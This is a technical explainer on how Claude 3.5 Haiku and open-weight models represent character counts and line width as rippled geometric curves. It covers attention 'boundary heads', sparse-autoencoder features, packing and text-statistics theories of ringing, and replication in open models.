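Because the heads multiply the number of tokens by a typical length, the count should be worst on lines full of unusually short or long tokens, such as strings of punctuation or long chemical names. Nobody has reported checking this. Other models may count characters in later layers than Haiku does. In the open models that T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested, linear probes read the count best from layer 3 or deeper.

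### Two descriptions of the same computation

The ten features and the curve describe the same activations. A count of 50, for example, is one point on the curve, which the features represent as a mixture of two active directions. If the curve were a flat circle, two neighbouring features could reproduce every point between them exactly, but it bends through six dimensions and leaves the plane of any two features. The features' reconstruction therefore has mild kinks where the active pair changes, though it stays close to the average activations.

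Gurnee and colleagues call this correspondence a duality, and it also applies to attention heads. When a boundary head compares the character count with the line width, describing the comparison in terms of features takes a weight for every pair of features. With ten features for the count and, say, ten for the width, that is 100 weights per head, whereas describing it in terms of the curve takes a single rotation.

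The researchers call the extra work a "complexity tax", because a list of features and their interactions may be a true description of the model but breaks a simple object into many pieces. Their own experience suggests, however, that the curve isn't always the better description. Probes alone had failed partly because the researchers didn't know that the model stores the line width only at newline tokens. They then found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines, and could tell them apart only after testing them on the wrapped texts. The features led them to the right quantities, and only then could they average over each count and see a curve.

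That last step also depends on knowing the quantity. Researchers can easily label every token with its character count, but most of what a language model represents has no such label. For predicting the next word, the part of the task that involves meaning, Gurnee and colleagues used only features. They describe their method of getting from features to a curve as proof that such a description can exist, not as a general method.

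### Do larger dictionaries split the curve?

A feature description is also less useful if it depends on the dictionary. In principle, a dictionary with more features could cut the same curve into finer pieces. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) modeled when this would happen in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. In their model, the $i$-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and giving $n$ features to one concept reduces the error on it to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the dictionary minimizes error by continuing to divide the common curves, so the number of concepts it represents grows more slowly than its size. In one simulation with a single very common curve, a dictionary with 100 million features represented only 3 million concepts.

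Gurnee and colleagues compared three feature dictionaries of different sizes for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The character-count features covered very similar ranges in all three, and the angles between their directions were also similar. The researchers suggest that the start of the line anchors the pattern, since a count can't go below zero.

Michaud and colleagues' experiments suggest another possible reason. Their autoencoders divided a perfect circle among dozens of features. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, extra features soon stopped helping. If the length of the count vector varies with the model's confidence, as Gurnee and colleagues propose, the character count is an example of the second case. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case is typical of real models.

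Some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku split, but by line width rather than character count. Three features respond roughly 20 to 45 characters into the line. One is active at all line widths, another activates more on wide lines, and the third activates more on tokens close to the end of the line. If the activation at a count of 30 depends on line width, averaging over all widths hides the difference, and the single character-count curve is a simplification.

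*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for caution. The paper describes two clean ways a dictionary can represent a curve. A small group of features can span the whole subspace and be active together at every point, or many features can each cover one stretch. The ten counting features are close to the second type. In practice, Bhalla and colleagues found that dictionaries often mix the two and produce redundant features with overlapping, irregular ranges, which they call dilution.

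In experiments with artificial data, dilution appeared when the autoencoder used many features at once. Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes, which doesn't test for this. They could also have missed dilution because they kept only features with smooth profiles and strong variation across counts, and a diluted feature would often fail that filter. A fairer test would count every feature that writes to the six-dimensional subspace, in dictionaries that differ in how many features they use per token.

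## Why the curves ripple

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the curve for the character count fills about six dimensions, although the count is a single number and an arc in two dimensions could hold all 150 counts in order. Gurnee and colleagues computed the cosine similarity of every pair of counts from the average activations, from the probes' weights and from the directions of the ten sparse features. In all three tables, neighbouring counts are alike, more distant counts have negative similarity, and counts further apart still have positive similarity again. An arc would not produce this pattern.

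Signal engineers call this kind of oscillation around a sharp peak "ringing". It occurs with ripple, the extra bending of a curve packed into few dimensions. GPT-2's position table has both. One explanation is based on the limited number of dimensions a model can devote to one quantity, and another on the statistics of text.

### Packing a sharp similarity into five dimensions

Suppose a model would ideally give each of 150 values a vector similar to its neighbours' vectors and at right angles to all the others. For simplicity, let the values lie on a circle, so that 150 is next to 1. Such vectors are easy to find in 150 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues work out the best approximation in fewer dimensions.

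The ideal similarities form a square table $X$ in which each entry depends only on how far apart the two values are, so $X_{ij} = f(i-j)$, where $f$ has a narrow peak at zero. Each row is the row above it, shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table (the vectors that it only scales) are waves that go round the circle a whole number of times. The eigenvalue of each wave is its Fourier coefficient, the amount of that wave in $f$. The best least-squares approximation in $k$ dimensions keeps only the waves with the $k$ largest eigenvalues.

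For a narrow peak, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, and these are nearly equal, because a spike contains many waves in similar amounts. With five dimensions, the approximation keeps a constant, the sine and cosine that go round once, and the sine and cosine that go round twice. If all five have equal weight, the value at angle $\theta$ gets the vector

$$p(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}\left(1,\ \sqrt2\cos\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin\theta,\ \sqrt2\cos2\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin2\theta\right)$$

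and two values separated by an angle $d$ have the similarity

$$p(\theta)\cdot p(\theta+d) = \frac{1 + 2\cos d + 2\cos 2d}{5}$$

| Angle between the values | 0° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

At zero distance, all the waves are at their maximum and add up to 1. If the sum included all 150 waves, they would cancel at all other distances. Five waves cancel only partly, which leaves the ringing.

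The pattern depends on the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, with only the constant and the first pair, the similarity falls steadily to −0.33 and does not rise again. In seven, it reaches zero at 51 degrees, then swings to −0.23, 0.16 and −0.14. More dimensions give a sharper central peak with more rings around it, and the rings disappear only when there are as many dimensions as values.

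Rippling makes neighbouring counts easier to tell apart. They are 2.4 degrees apart on a plain circle, 3.4 on the five-dimensional curve and 4.8 on the seven-dimensional one. Rippling also creates a false resemblance between distant values, but an attention head can tolerate this. If the head multiplies its scores by 10 before the softmax, a value on the opposite side of the five-dimensional curve gets about a three-thousandth of the weight of the true match.

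Preprocessing also affects how much ringing a plot shows. Subtracting the average vector removes the constant term, and the same curve then has a similarity of −0.56 at 108 degrees and 0 at 180. Published tables of such similarities are therefore comparable only if the average was handled the same way in each.

In terms of sparse features, ringing is the interference between features for distant ranges of counts, which have to share the same six dimensions.

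### Points that attract and repel

The construction above assumes that the model finds the mathematically best approximation. Gurnee and colleagues also simulated a process without this assumption. They placed 100 points at random on a sphere in six-dimensional space and numbered them in a ring. Each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side, a range chosen to match the typical error of the character-count probes, and repels all the others. Friction slows the points, and the program puts them back on the sphere after every small step.

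The points settle into a closed curve that winds through all six dimensions, and their similarity table has two rings. Narrowing the attractive zone or adding dimensions makes the curve bend more and the ringing stronger. As the number of points grows and the zone narrows, the curve approaches one that fills the whole sphere. The simulation can get stuck in a poor arrangement. Widening the zone and then narrowing it again usually fixes this.

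The published force law doesn't quite match this description. For two points $m$ places apart in the ring and a distance $r$ apart in space, the attraction within the zone is

$$\frac{1 - (m-1)/2}{r}$$

The formula gives zero at the third neighbour and negative values, meaning repulsion, from the fourth to the sixth. Dividing by the width of the zone instead of by 2 would fit the description, so the formula may contain an error.

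The simulation shows that packing many points into few dimensions is enough to produce ripples and ringing. The researchers built the attraction and repulsion in by hand, so the simulation doesn't show that training exerts such forces on a model's count vectors.

In three dimensions, the points form a curve like the seam of a baseball. The five-dimensional formula helps explain this shape, because adding one of the faster waves to a circle as a third coordinate gives a curve that goes round once while rising and falling twice, $(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ h\cos2\theta)$. Gurnee and colleagues point out that colours, dates of the year and years of the twentieth century trace similar curves in language models.

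Character counts have two ends, so treating their curve as a circle is a simplification. On a closed curve made of three pairs of waves, the best linear probe would reach an $R^2$ of only 0.83, because its prediction would have to jump from 150 back to 1. The probe scores much higher on Haiku's activations, which suggests an open curve.

### Which rippled curves can slide

Packing alone is not enough, because boundary heads require a linear map that slides the curve along itself. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a generic rippled curve, such as the one in their simulation, has no such map.

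A single linear map takes each point on the curve made of waves to the next. In the full 150 dimensions, shifting every coordinate by one place takes each value's vector to the next. This shift leaves the table $X$ unchanged, so it never mixes the waves that the approximation keeps with those it drops, and it still works in the smaller space. In the five-dimensional example, sliding the curve by ten counts leaves the constant alone, rotates the first pair of coordinates by 24 degrees and rotates the second pair by 48.

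Haiku's curve can slide too, since the boundary heads slide it. So the limit on dimensions can explain why the curve bends, but not why it bends so regularly. One conjecture is that training favours curves that heads can slide.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested how well a combination of waves fits Haiku's curve. A given number of waves explains at most 10 per cent less variance than the same number of principal components, which by definition explain the most variance possible for that number of directions. They attribute the gap to the counting features, which cover wider ranges at higher counts, whereas a sine wave has the same wavelength at a count of 10 as at 140. Stretching the scale of counts before fitting the waves would test this explanation. As with GPT-2's helix, a close fit to waves is limited evidence in any case.

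### Ripples from the statistics of text

Karkada and colleagues reach the same kind of curve without any shortage of dimensions. Their theory covers word embeddings such as word2vec, an early method that gives each word one fixed vector and learns only from which words appear near each other. Let $P_i$ be how often word $i$ appears and $P_{ij}$ how often words $i$ and $j$ appear close together. The embeddings then approximate the table

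$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

whose entries are positive for words that occur together more often than chance would predict. The principal components of the embeddings are the eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues.

For the months, the entry depends mostly on the interval between the two months, so $M$ has the same structure as the ideal table $X$, and its eigenvectors are again waves. The measured co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the interval. In that case the wave that completes $n$ cycles a year has the amplitude

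$$a_n \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the interval over which co-occurrence falls by a factor of about 2.7, as a fraction of half a year. The amplitude falls with $n$, so the first two principal components show a circle. The faster waves come next and add the ripples.

For quantities with two ends, such as historical years, the waves no longer complete a whole number of cycles. The slowest wave completes between half a cycle and a full one over the whole range, so it can track the value almost linearly. This would explain why linear probes recover dates so well from curved representations. When Karkada and colleagues plotted word embeddings of years on pairs of principal components, they found the looping curves produced by plotting two sine waves of different frequencies against each other.

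*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry and repeats the test on the months of the year, using 17 million tokens of Wikipedia. The interval between two months alone predicts their co-occurrence with an $R^2$ of 0.87. In four principal components, the embeddings form two circles. Successive months are typically 31 degrees apart on one and 66 on the other, compared with the predicted 30 and 60. The embeddings have an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the predicted vectors, compared with 0.35 when the month labels are shuffled. In three dimensions, the months again lie on a saddle-shaped loop like the seam of a baseball.

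Karkada and colleagues deleted the co-occurrences between months from the table and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, though the researchers left out "May" because of its other meanings. They explain that the circle reflects many words that vary with the seasons, not only the months. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and a handful of such words is enough to restore the order of the months.

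### Similarity as a measure of distance

A more general link between text and geometry comes from Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They treat a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as the number of days between two dates. Their main hypothesis is that for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the representations is a decreasing function $g$ of the squared distance $D^2$ between the values. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance in activation space is then

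$$2 - 2\,g(D^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,D^2$$

The length of any stretch of the curve is therefore $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times the corresponding distance in the concept. For the five-dimensional curve above, this factor is $\sqrt2$ per radian, compared with 1 for a plain circle. Ripples make the curve longer without changing the order or relative spacing of the values along it.

The researchers tested this on representations of the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small. The years lie along the curve in almost perfect order, but their spacing doesn't match the number of years between them. It does match, with a correlation of 0.99, on a logarithmic scale of how long each year was before 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. The researchers chose this scale after the plain one had failed, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. But it resembles the widening ranges in Haiku's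 character count. In both cases, resolution is finest near a reference point, which is the present for years and the start of the line for character counts.

This theory doesn't constrain distant values, so it allows ringing but doesn't predict it. For dates of the year in an OpenAI embedding model, distance along the curve has a correlation of 0.97 with calendar distance, but the cosine similarity of distant dates doesn't follow the calendar.

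Modell and colleagues suggest that extra dimensions are also useful because they let the next layer compute more functions of a value with a single linear step. A curve in $p+2$ dimensions can make every polynomial up to degree $p$ available this way. They also show why earlier work may have missed ripples. In Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months look like flat circles on two principal components but rise and fall along the third.

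### Word distributions at each position

Cirrincione applies a similar idea to token positions. Some words are more common at the start of a text than in the middle, so each position $i$ has its own distribution over words, $\mu_i$. He proposes that the distance between two position vectors should equal the Hellinger distance between their distributions:

$$d_H(\mu_i,\mu_j) = \sqrt{\sum_v\left(\sqrt{\mu_i(v)}-\sqrt{\mu_j(v)}\right)^2}$$

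The sum runs over all words $v$. If this distance depends only on how far apart the positions are, the best position vectors are approximately sine waves, again because each row in the table of distances is a shifted copy of the others.

With enough dimensions, position vectors can always reproduce these distances exactly, because the formula is the ordinary straight-line distance between the vectors of square roots. Cirrincione argues that they can't because the space of distributions is curved, but his own experiments find an exact copy. The optimum does lie on a sphere, because the probabilities at each position add up to 1, so every vector of square roots has length 1.

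There is little evidence that trained models follow this optimum. In a pretrained BERT further trained on short sentences from a sentiment dataset, the distances between position vectors had a correlation of only 0.17 with the Hellinger distances. Part of the mismatch may be because BERT originally learned its position vectors from other text. For longer film reviews, the exact optimum needs 254 dimensions for 256 positions, as would be expected if much of the measured difference between positions were sampling noise.

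### Where the explanations differ

The limit on dimensions and the statistics of text explain the curves with the same mathematics. Both explanations start from a table in which similarity depends only on distance, and both produce waves, ordered from slowest to fastest. Loops, ripples and baseball seams are therefore not evidence for one explanation over the other.

A sharp peak reduced to a few dimensions rings strongly because all the remaining waves have nearly equal weight. Exponential co-occurrence gives the faster waves less weight, so it rings less. The table compares the two on a circle, for a co-occurrence that falls by a factor of 2.7 every 57 degrees (about two months on the calendar). All three rows include the constant term.

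| Angle between the values | 0° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp peak, five dimensions | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Exponential co-occurrence, all dimensions | 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Exponential co-occurrence, five dimensions | 1 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

With all its dimensions, the exponential curve ripples but doesn't ring, because similarity falls with distance and never rebounds. Subtracting the average makes the similarity of distant points negative, reaching −0.34 on the opposite side, but doesn't create a rebound. Cutting the centered curve to five dimensions adds only a faint rebound. The clear rebound in Haiku's character counts therefore fits a shortage of dimensions better.

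The change across layers supports the same explanation. Gurnee and colleagues found that the outer rings get higher as the probes' ranges narrow over the first four layers, as expected if a sharper estimate has to fit into few dimensions. Fixed statistics of text alone don't predict this change.

These measurements come from averages over groups of tokens. Bassi and Tomar stress that the averages in their own study describe the centre of each group, not individual tokens. Averaging probably hides some ripple rather than creating it. If the model's estimates scatter by about 5 characters, averaging shrinks a wave that completes one cycle over 150 characters by about 2 per cent, one that completes three cycles over the same distance by 18 per cent, and one that completes six by 55 per cent.

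The months are better evidence that the ripples come from the statistics of text. A model with hundreds of dimensions could easily give each of the twelve months its own direction, but they form a rippled loop whose shape the co-occurrence table predicts in detail. Character counts have no such table, because no word means "42 characters into the line" and the model has to compute the count afresh for every token. The theorem of Karkada and colleagues doesn't cover this case, although they report that its predictions also hold for representations of words in large language models.

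Learned position tables fit neither explanation well. Most OPT models have the same packing problem as GPT-2 but lack its regular oscillation. Scrambling the training text barely changed the weak pattern in Luo and Love's neuroscience models, so word order can't cause it.

Both explanations can also apply at once. The text determines which values should be similar, and the number of dimensions limits how much of that pattern the model can preserve. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports something like this in autoencoders with too few dimensions for all their features. Features that the autoencoder reconstructs badly still end up near related ones, because it projects them onto directions that correlated features share.

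Training small models on the same wrapped text with residual streams of different widths would help separate the two explanations. If the shortage of dimensions shapes the curve, a wider stream should narrow the central peak and move the rings inwards. If the text alone shapes it, the similarities should barely change.

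## How the model detects the end of a line and decides to break it

To decide whether to break a line, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to estimate the line width from earlier lines, compare it with the current character count to work out how many characters remain, and check whether the next word fits. Gurnee and colleagues traced these steps to different tokens and layers.

### Measuring earlier lines

Haiku represents line width on the newline tokens. A family of sparse features responds to the number of characters between a newline and the one before it, and the features' ranges overlap like those of the character-count features. The model seems to compute this number much as it computes the character count, by summing the outputs of several heads, but it uses partly different heads. This is probably because the counting heads use the last newline as an attention sink, which has to work differently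 when the current token is itself a newline.

At least one of the line-width heads also has other functions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) used a visualisation tool to see which tokens this head attends to in ordinary text. The head attends from each newline to the previous one, as expected, but it also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability".

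These three behaviours form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, so they are probably unrelated. The extra behaviours shouldn't disturb line breaking much, because they occur at tokens other than newlines. But we can't reliably infer the rest of a head's behaviour from its role in one task. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, although the tokeniser splits every year up to 1999 in the same way.

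### Combining several past lines

The number on a newline is the length of the line that has just ended, which in wrapped text is often a few characters less than the line width. Gurnee and colleagues leave open how Haiku combines several such lengths into one estimate. They suggest that it might take the maximum over all earlier lines, or an average that gives recent lines more weight. The Gettysburg sentence, wrapped at 40 characters, shows how the two differ. In this version of the average, each new line counts for half:

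| Line | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 34 | 40 | 39 | 37 | 22 |
| Maximum so far | 34 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Weighted average | 34 | 37 | 38 | 37.5 | 29.8 |

The maximum reaches the exact width at the second line and isn't affected by the fifth, which is short only because the sentence ends. However, one long web address on its own line would raise the maximum for the rest of the document. The average would recover within a few more lines, but it usually falls a little short of the width. A roughly constant shortfall would do little harm, because the heads that read the width could learn to correct for it.

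Alternatively, each newline could keep its own line's length, and the heads that compare count and width could compare the count with all of these lengths at once, with no earlier step combining them.

The aluminum prompt can't show whether the model estimates line width from the maximum, the weighted average or the last complete line alone, because all three predict a break. Its two complete lines have 49 and 47 characters, and the third stops at 42. That leaves 7 characters by the maximum, 6 by the weighted average and 5 by the last complete line, while "aluminum." needs ten, including the space before it. A better test would put one unusually short or long line among regular ones and see where the model breaks the next line.

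### A boundary head

The model stores the character count at the current token and the line width at an earlier newline, so it needs attention to compare them. Gurnee and colleagues traced the attribution graph back from the predicted newline and found a head that makes this comparison. The two features that contributed most to the head's attention score were one at the earlier newline, for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters, and one at the current token, for a count of 35 to 50.

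To see how the head treats every combination of count and width, they trained 150 probes for line width to go with the 150 for character count. They multiplied the width probes by the head's key matrix and the count probes by its query matrix (the two factors of the QK matrix), and compared the results by cosine similarity. Gurnee and colleagues report these patterns:

| Where the probes are compared | Best match for count $i$ | Highest cosine similarity |
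|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Width $i$ | About 0.25 |
| Inside the boundary head | A width slightly above $i$ | About 1 |
| Inside a random head of the same layer | Almost no structure | – |

A similarity of 0.25 is an angle of about 76 degrees, so in the residual stream the two curves lie mostly in different dimensions. The QK matrix therefore has to do more than turn one curve. It brings both curves into the same few dimensions and slides one along the other, as an idealised previous-token head does with positions. The attention score for a newline that records width $w$ is then roughly

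$$s(i, w) = \beta\, f(w - i - \varepsilon)$$

where $f$ is a function with its peak at zero, $\varepsilon$ is the head's offset and $\beta$ sets how sharply the head attends. With an offset of 5, for example, a count of 45 matches a width of 50, and a count of 115 matches a width of 120. One matrix thus works for every line width, and attention to the newline rises as the line fills up.

Gurnee and colleagues note that the mechanism also works for separators other than single newlines, such as double newlines or the vertical bars in tables, because the QK matrix handles only the offset while the OV matrix copies the type of separator.

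### Why ringing does little harm

The ringing of the character-count curve also appears in the boundary head's comparisons, where it could make the head signal the end of a line much too early. Softmax suppresses the ringing because it turns differences between scores into ratios between attention weights.

On the five-dimensional curve from the packing argument, a $\beta$ of 10 reduces the ring's weight to about 1/3000 of a perfect match's. If the newline gets 90 per cent of the head's attention at a perfect match, and the other tokens' scores don't change, it gets 0.3 per cent at the top of the ring.

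The protection depends on $\beta$. If $\beta$ were 3 and a perfect match still gave the newline 90 per cent of the attention, the ring would give it 45 per cent, a serious false alarm. A boundary head therefore needs large scores as well as the right offset.

### Three heads for one distance

A single boundary head can't measure how many characters remain on the line. Its attention to the newline rises to a peak and falls again, so two different distances can produce the same output. For example, Gurnee and colleagues describe a head, boundary head 0, that responds similarly to 5 and 17 characters remaining. If the next word is "aluminum.", the model should break the line when 5 characters remain but not when 17 do.

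Haiku uses three boundary heads in the same layer, each with a different offset. The table shows how this helps, using invented heads whose responses peak at 3, 11 and 19 characters remaining and fall to zero over 12 characters on either side:

| Characters remaining | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head with peak at 3 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
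| Head with peak at 11 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Head with peak at 19 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

The middle head has the same response to 5 and 17, but the other two tell them apart.

To measure the real heads' outputs, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for the number of characters remaining, up to 40. They plotted each head's output on the first two principal components of this quantity, which account for 92 per cent of the variance. Head 0's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, head 1's at 10 to 20, and head 2's at 5 to 15. Each output moves almost along a straight line, as expected if a head writes nearly the same vector every time and only the amount varies. The three outputs sum to a curve in two dimensions with evenly spaced points.

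After finding one boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there would be others, because one head's nearly straight output can't produce the curve alone. This prediction is better evidence for the geometric account than a description fitted afterwards would be. They also found boundary heads in other layers, usually in sets of about three with similar relative offsets.

### Testing the characters remaining

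About a third of the way through the model, the boundary heads activate a family of features, each for a different distance from the end of the line. To check that the model uses this distance, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the two experiments they had run on the character count.

Ablating the two-dimensional subspace again damaged predictions mainly where the next token was a newline. On the last token of the aluminum prompt, substituting the average vector for a different number of remaining characters changed the model's prediction of a newline. Since "aluminum." needs ten characters, a newline should be likely when the substituted number is below ten and unlikely otherwise.

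The substitution is again the more informative test, but Gurnee and colleagues ran it on a single prompt and tested only Haiku. In its replication in open models, T-Tech measured newline accuracy and the character-count curve but didn't look for boundary heads.

### Does the next word fit?

The boundary features respond to the number of characters left on the line, which is 8 in the aluminum prompt, regardless of the next word. Later layers have to compare this number with the length of the predicted word. By then both numbers are represented at the current token, so the model can compare them without attention.

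Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations about 90 per cent of the way through the model for each number of characters remaining and each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. The averages for the two quantities form two gently curved lines in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If $r$ is the number of characters remaining and $n$ is the number that the next word needs, an idealised version is

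$$h = r\,u + n\,v$$

where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The dot product of $h$ with $v - u$ is $n - r$. It is positive if the word is too long and zero or negative if it fits, so one flat boundary separates all the cases that call for a break from all the others. Gurnee and colleagues give the condition for a break as $i - j \ge 0$, with $i$ for the characters remaining and $j$ for the next token's length, but by those definitions this is the condition for the word to fit.

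They illustrate the task with two prompts that share their first two lines. The third line is "element with atomic number 50, also called" in one and "element with atomic number 13, also called" in the other. With a line width of 50, and counting a space before each word and a full stop after it, the calculation is:

| Next word | tin | aluminum |
|---|---|---|
| Character count so far | 42 | 42 |
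| Characters remaining, $r$ | 8 | 8 |
| Characters needed, $n$ | 5 | 10 |
| $n - r$ | −3 | 2 |
| Correct next token | tin | newline |

The lines don't have to be perfectly straight for this to work. Let $f(r)$ be the position of $r$ along $u$, and $g(n)$ the position of $n$ along $v$. The same boundary sorts every pair correctly as long as

$$g(r) \le f(r) < g(r+1)$$

for every $r$. The two scales therefore have to agree to within one character. That is much easier over a range of 15 than over 150, which may be why these lines need so little curvature.

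Unlike the boundary heads' comparison, where the score has to peak at a particular distance, this one only has to determine which of two numbers is larger. Hindupur and colleagues found the same arrangement in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

When Gurnee and colleagues applied the boundary to real text, it predicted newlines with an AUC of 0.91. This means that 91 per cent of the time, a random token before a newline lies further on the "break" side than a random token elsewhere. Some of the error comes from reducing the activations to three dimensions, and some from Haiku's wrong guesses about the next word. The method ignored those wrong guesses by assuming that the model always predicts the true next token.

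The 0.91 figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. Line breaks occur only near the end of a line, so the number of characters remaining would predict many of them without information about the next word. Gurnee and colleagues don't report how much the word's length adds. They also didn't intervene on this geometry, so the result shows that a simple linear rule could make the decision, but not that later layers apply it.

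### Features that call for a break or prevent one

The aluminum attribution graph gives some evidence of how the model combines the two numbers. Its most influential feature is a late one that is active when the next word would overrun the line. This feature raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Its two strongest inputs are a feature for saying "aluminum" and a boundary feature that the boundary head activates.

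Gurnee and colleagues call such features break predictors. Break suppressors are active when the next token would only just fit, and they lower the probability of a newline. Both come in families that cover different combinations of token length and remaining space.

Some of these features, including some of the suppressors, also lower the probability of long tokens in general. This is useful if the model has predicted the next word wrongly and the line doesn't break, because whatever comes next must still be short enough to fit.

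Break predictors can also be active before a token that has no width. Haiku's tokeniser has a token that marks the next letter as a capital, and this token has to stay next to the word it modifies, so if "Aluminum" doesn't fit on the line, the newline must come before the marker.

Gurnee and colleagues found another family of newline features for the number of characters still free when the line ended. This number helps predict the next word, which must have been too long to fit. The first Gettysburg line leaves 6 characters free. A word of 5 letters or fewer would have fitted with its space, so the next word must have at least 6 letters, and "fathers" has 7.

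### Words of several tokens and uncertain words

The linear rule compares the space left with the length of one token, but many words consist of several tokens. Suppose 12 characters remain and the next word is "interpretability". Its first token, "interpret", needs 10 characters with the space and would fit, but the whole word needs 17. To break in the right place, the model has to estimate the length of tokens it hasn't yet produced. Gurnee and colleagues accept that some further mechanism must do this, but they couldn't identify it.

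It is also unclear what happens when several next words are plausible. An ideal predictor would compute each word's probability as if there were no line limit, keep the probabilities of words that fit, and move the rest to the newline. If "aluminum" had a probability of 0.7 and "tin" 0.3, with 8 characters left, the newline would get 0.7 and "tin" would keep 0.3.

Haiku doesn't seem to do this. Gurnee and colleagues compared its predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without newlines, and the two distributions were quite different. Removing the newlines also changes the kind of text the model receives, which could account for part of the difference.

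### Disrupting the count with inserted characters

Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to look for inputs that would make the model misjudge a line. They examined the counting heads on other kinds of text and found that some heads that usually attend from a newline to the previous newline attend to the string @@ instead. This string is a delimiter in git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file, and where it can make sense to start counting somewhere other than the newline.

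They then inserted @@ into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of its lines. The heads now attended to @@ as well as to the previous newline, and the model's newline prediction broke down.

This result could arise because boundary heads respond to counts slightly below the line width. If the heads measure an earlier line from @@, the line seems shorter, but the model need not break sooner. For example, if a line of 49 characters is measured as 29, the current count of 42 is already well past that width and matches no boundary head. Gurnee and colleagues don't test this explanation, and the heads' split attention may instead produce a mixture of the two lengths.

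To check whether any odd insertion would have the same effect, they tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions, half of them a repeated character. Most strings moderately lowered the probability of a newline from its original 0.79, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. Repeated characters were no more disruptive than unequal pairs. Only a few strings seriously disrupted the prediction, including @@, >>, }}, || and ;|, and most of these are common in code or as delimiters.

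The strings that drew more attention away from the usual tokens also tended to lower the newline's probability more. This correlation supports the proposed mechanism, but signs of code could also make the model less likely to predict line wrapping at all, whatever the heads measure. One could test this by leaving @@ in the prompt and restoring the heads' original attention patterns. If the model then predicted the newline again, the diverted attention would be the cause.

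Another of the group's experiments counts against the alternative explanation. They asked the model which of two lines was shorter, and inserting @@ into one of them changed its answer. The correct answer doesn't depend on whether the text is likely to be wrapped. The effect held for both orders of the answer choices and depended on the length of the text after @@. When that text was longer than the other line, the model chose the other line as the shorter one, as it should if it starts measuring at @@.

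## The same geometry in other models and other counting tasks

Only Anthropic has the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outsiders can't check its character-count curve or boundary heads. Since 2025, researchers have looked for the same structures in models with public weights. Some repeated the line-breaking study, and others studied a different task and found very similar attention heads.

### Line breaking in open models

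Viacheslav Sinii and Nikita Balagansky of T-Tech took 1,000 web documents without line breaks, wrapped them at 150 characters and labelled each token with its character count. Besides GPT-2, they tested models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and from Pythia, a set of research models by EleutherAI. Some tokenisers merge a line break with spaces or other characters, so they treated every token that contains a newline as a newline. These are the shares of line breaks at which a newline was the model's top prediction:

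| Model | Newline accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, small to XL | 12.3–19.7% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 39.0% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and larger | 60.7–67.8% |
| Gemma-3 | 63.9–75.1% |
| Gemma-2 | 71.1–78.1% |

The score covers only the places where a line should break, so false alarms don't lower it. A model that predicted a newline after every word would score 100 per cent.

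GPT-2 XL has about 1.5 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as Pythia-410m, but scores 44 points lower. T-Tech infers that size alone isn't enough and that the formatting in the training data seems to matter more. This is plausible because Pythia was trained on the Pile, a public collection that includes source code, emails and court opinions, which often have lines of fixed width, while GPT-2 was trained on web pages. Gurnee and colleagues also cite a study that sorted the skills of a Pythia model with only 70 million parameters into clusters and found line breaking in fixed-width text among the top 400.

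But the comparison doesn't isolate the training data. GPT-2 is the only family in the test with a learned position table, and the others use RoPE. Accuracy also depends on size within a family, rising 28 points from Pythia-160m to Pythia-410m and more than 20 from the smallest Qwen3 to the next. GPT-Neo, an earlier EleutherAI family, would be a useful check because it has a learned position table like GPT-2's but was trained on the Pile.

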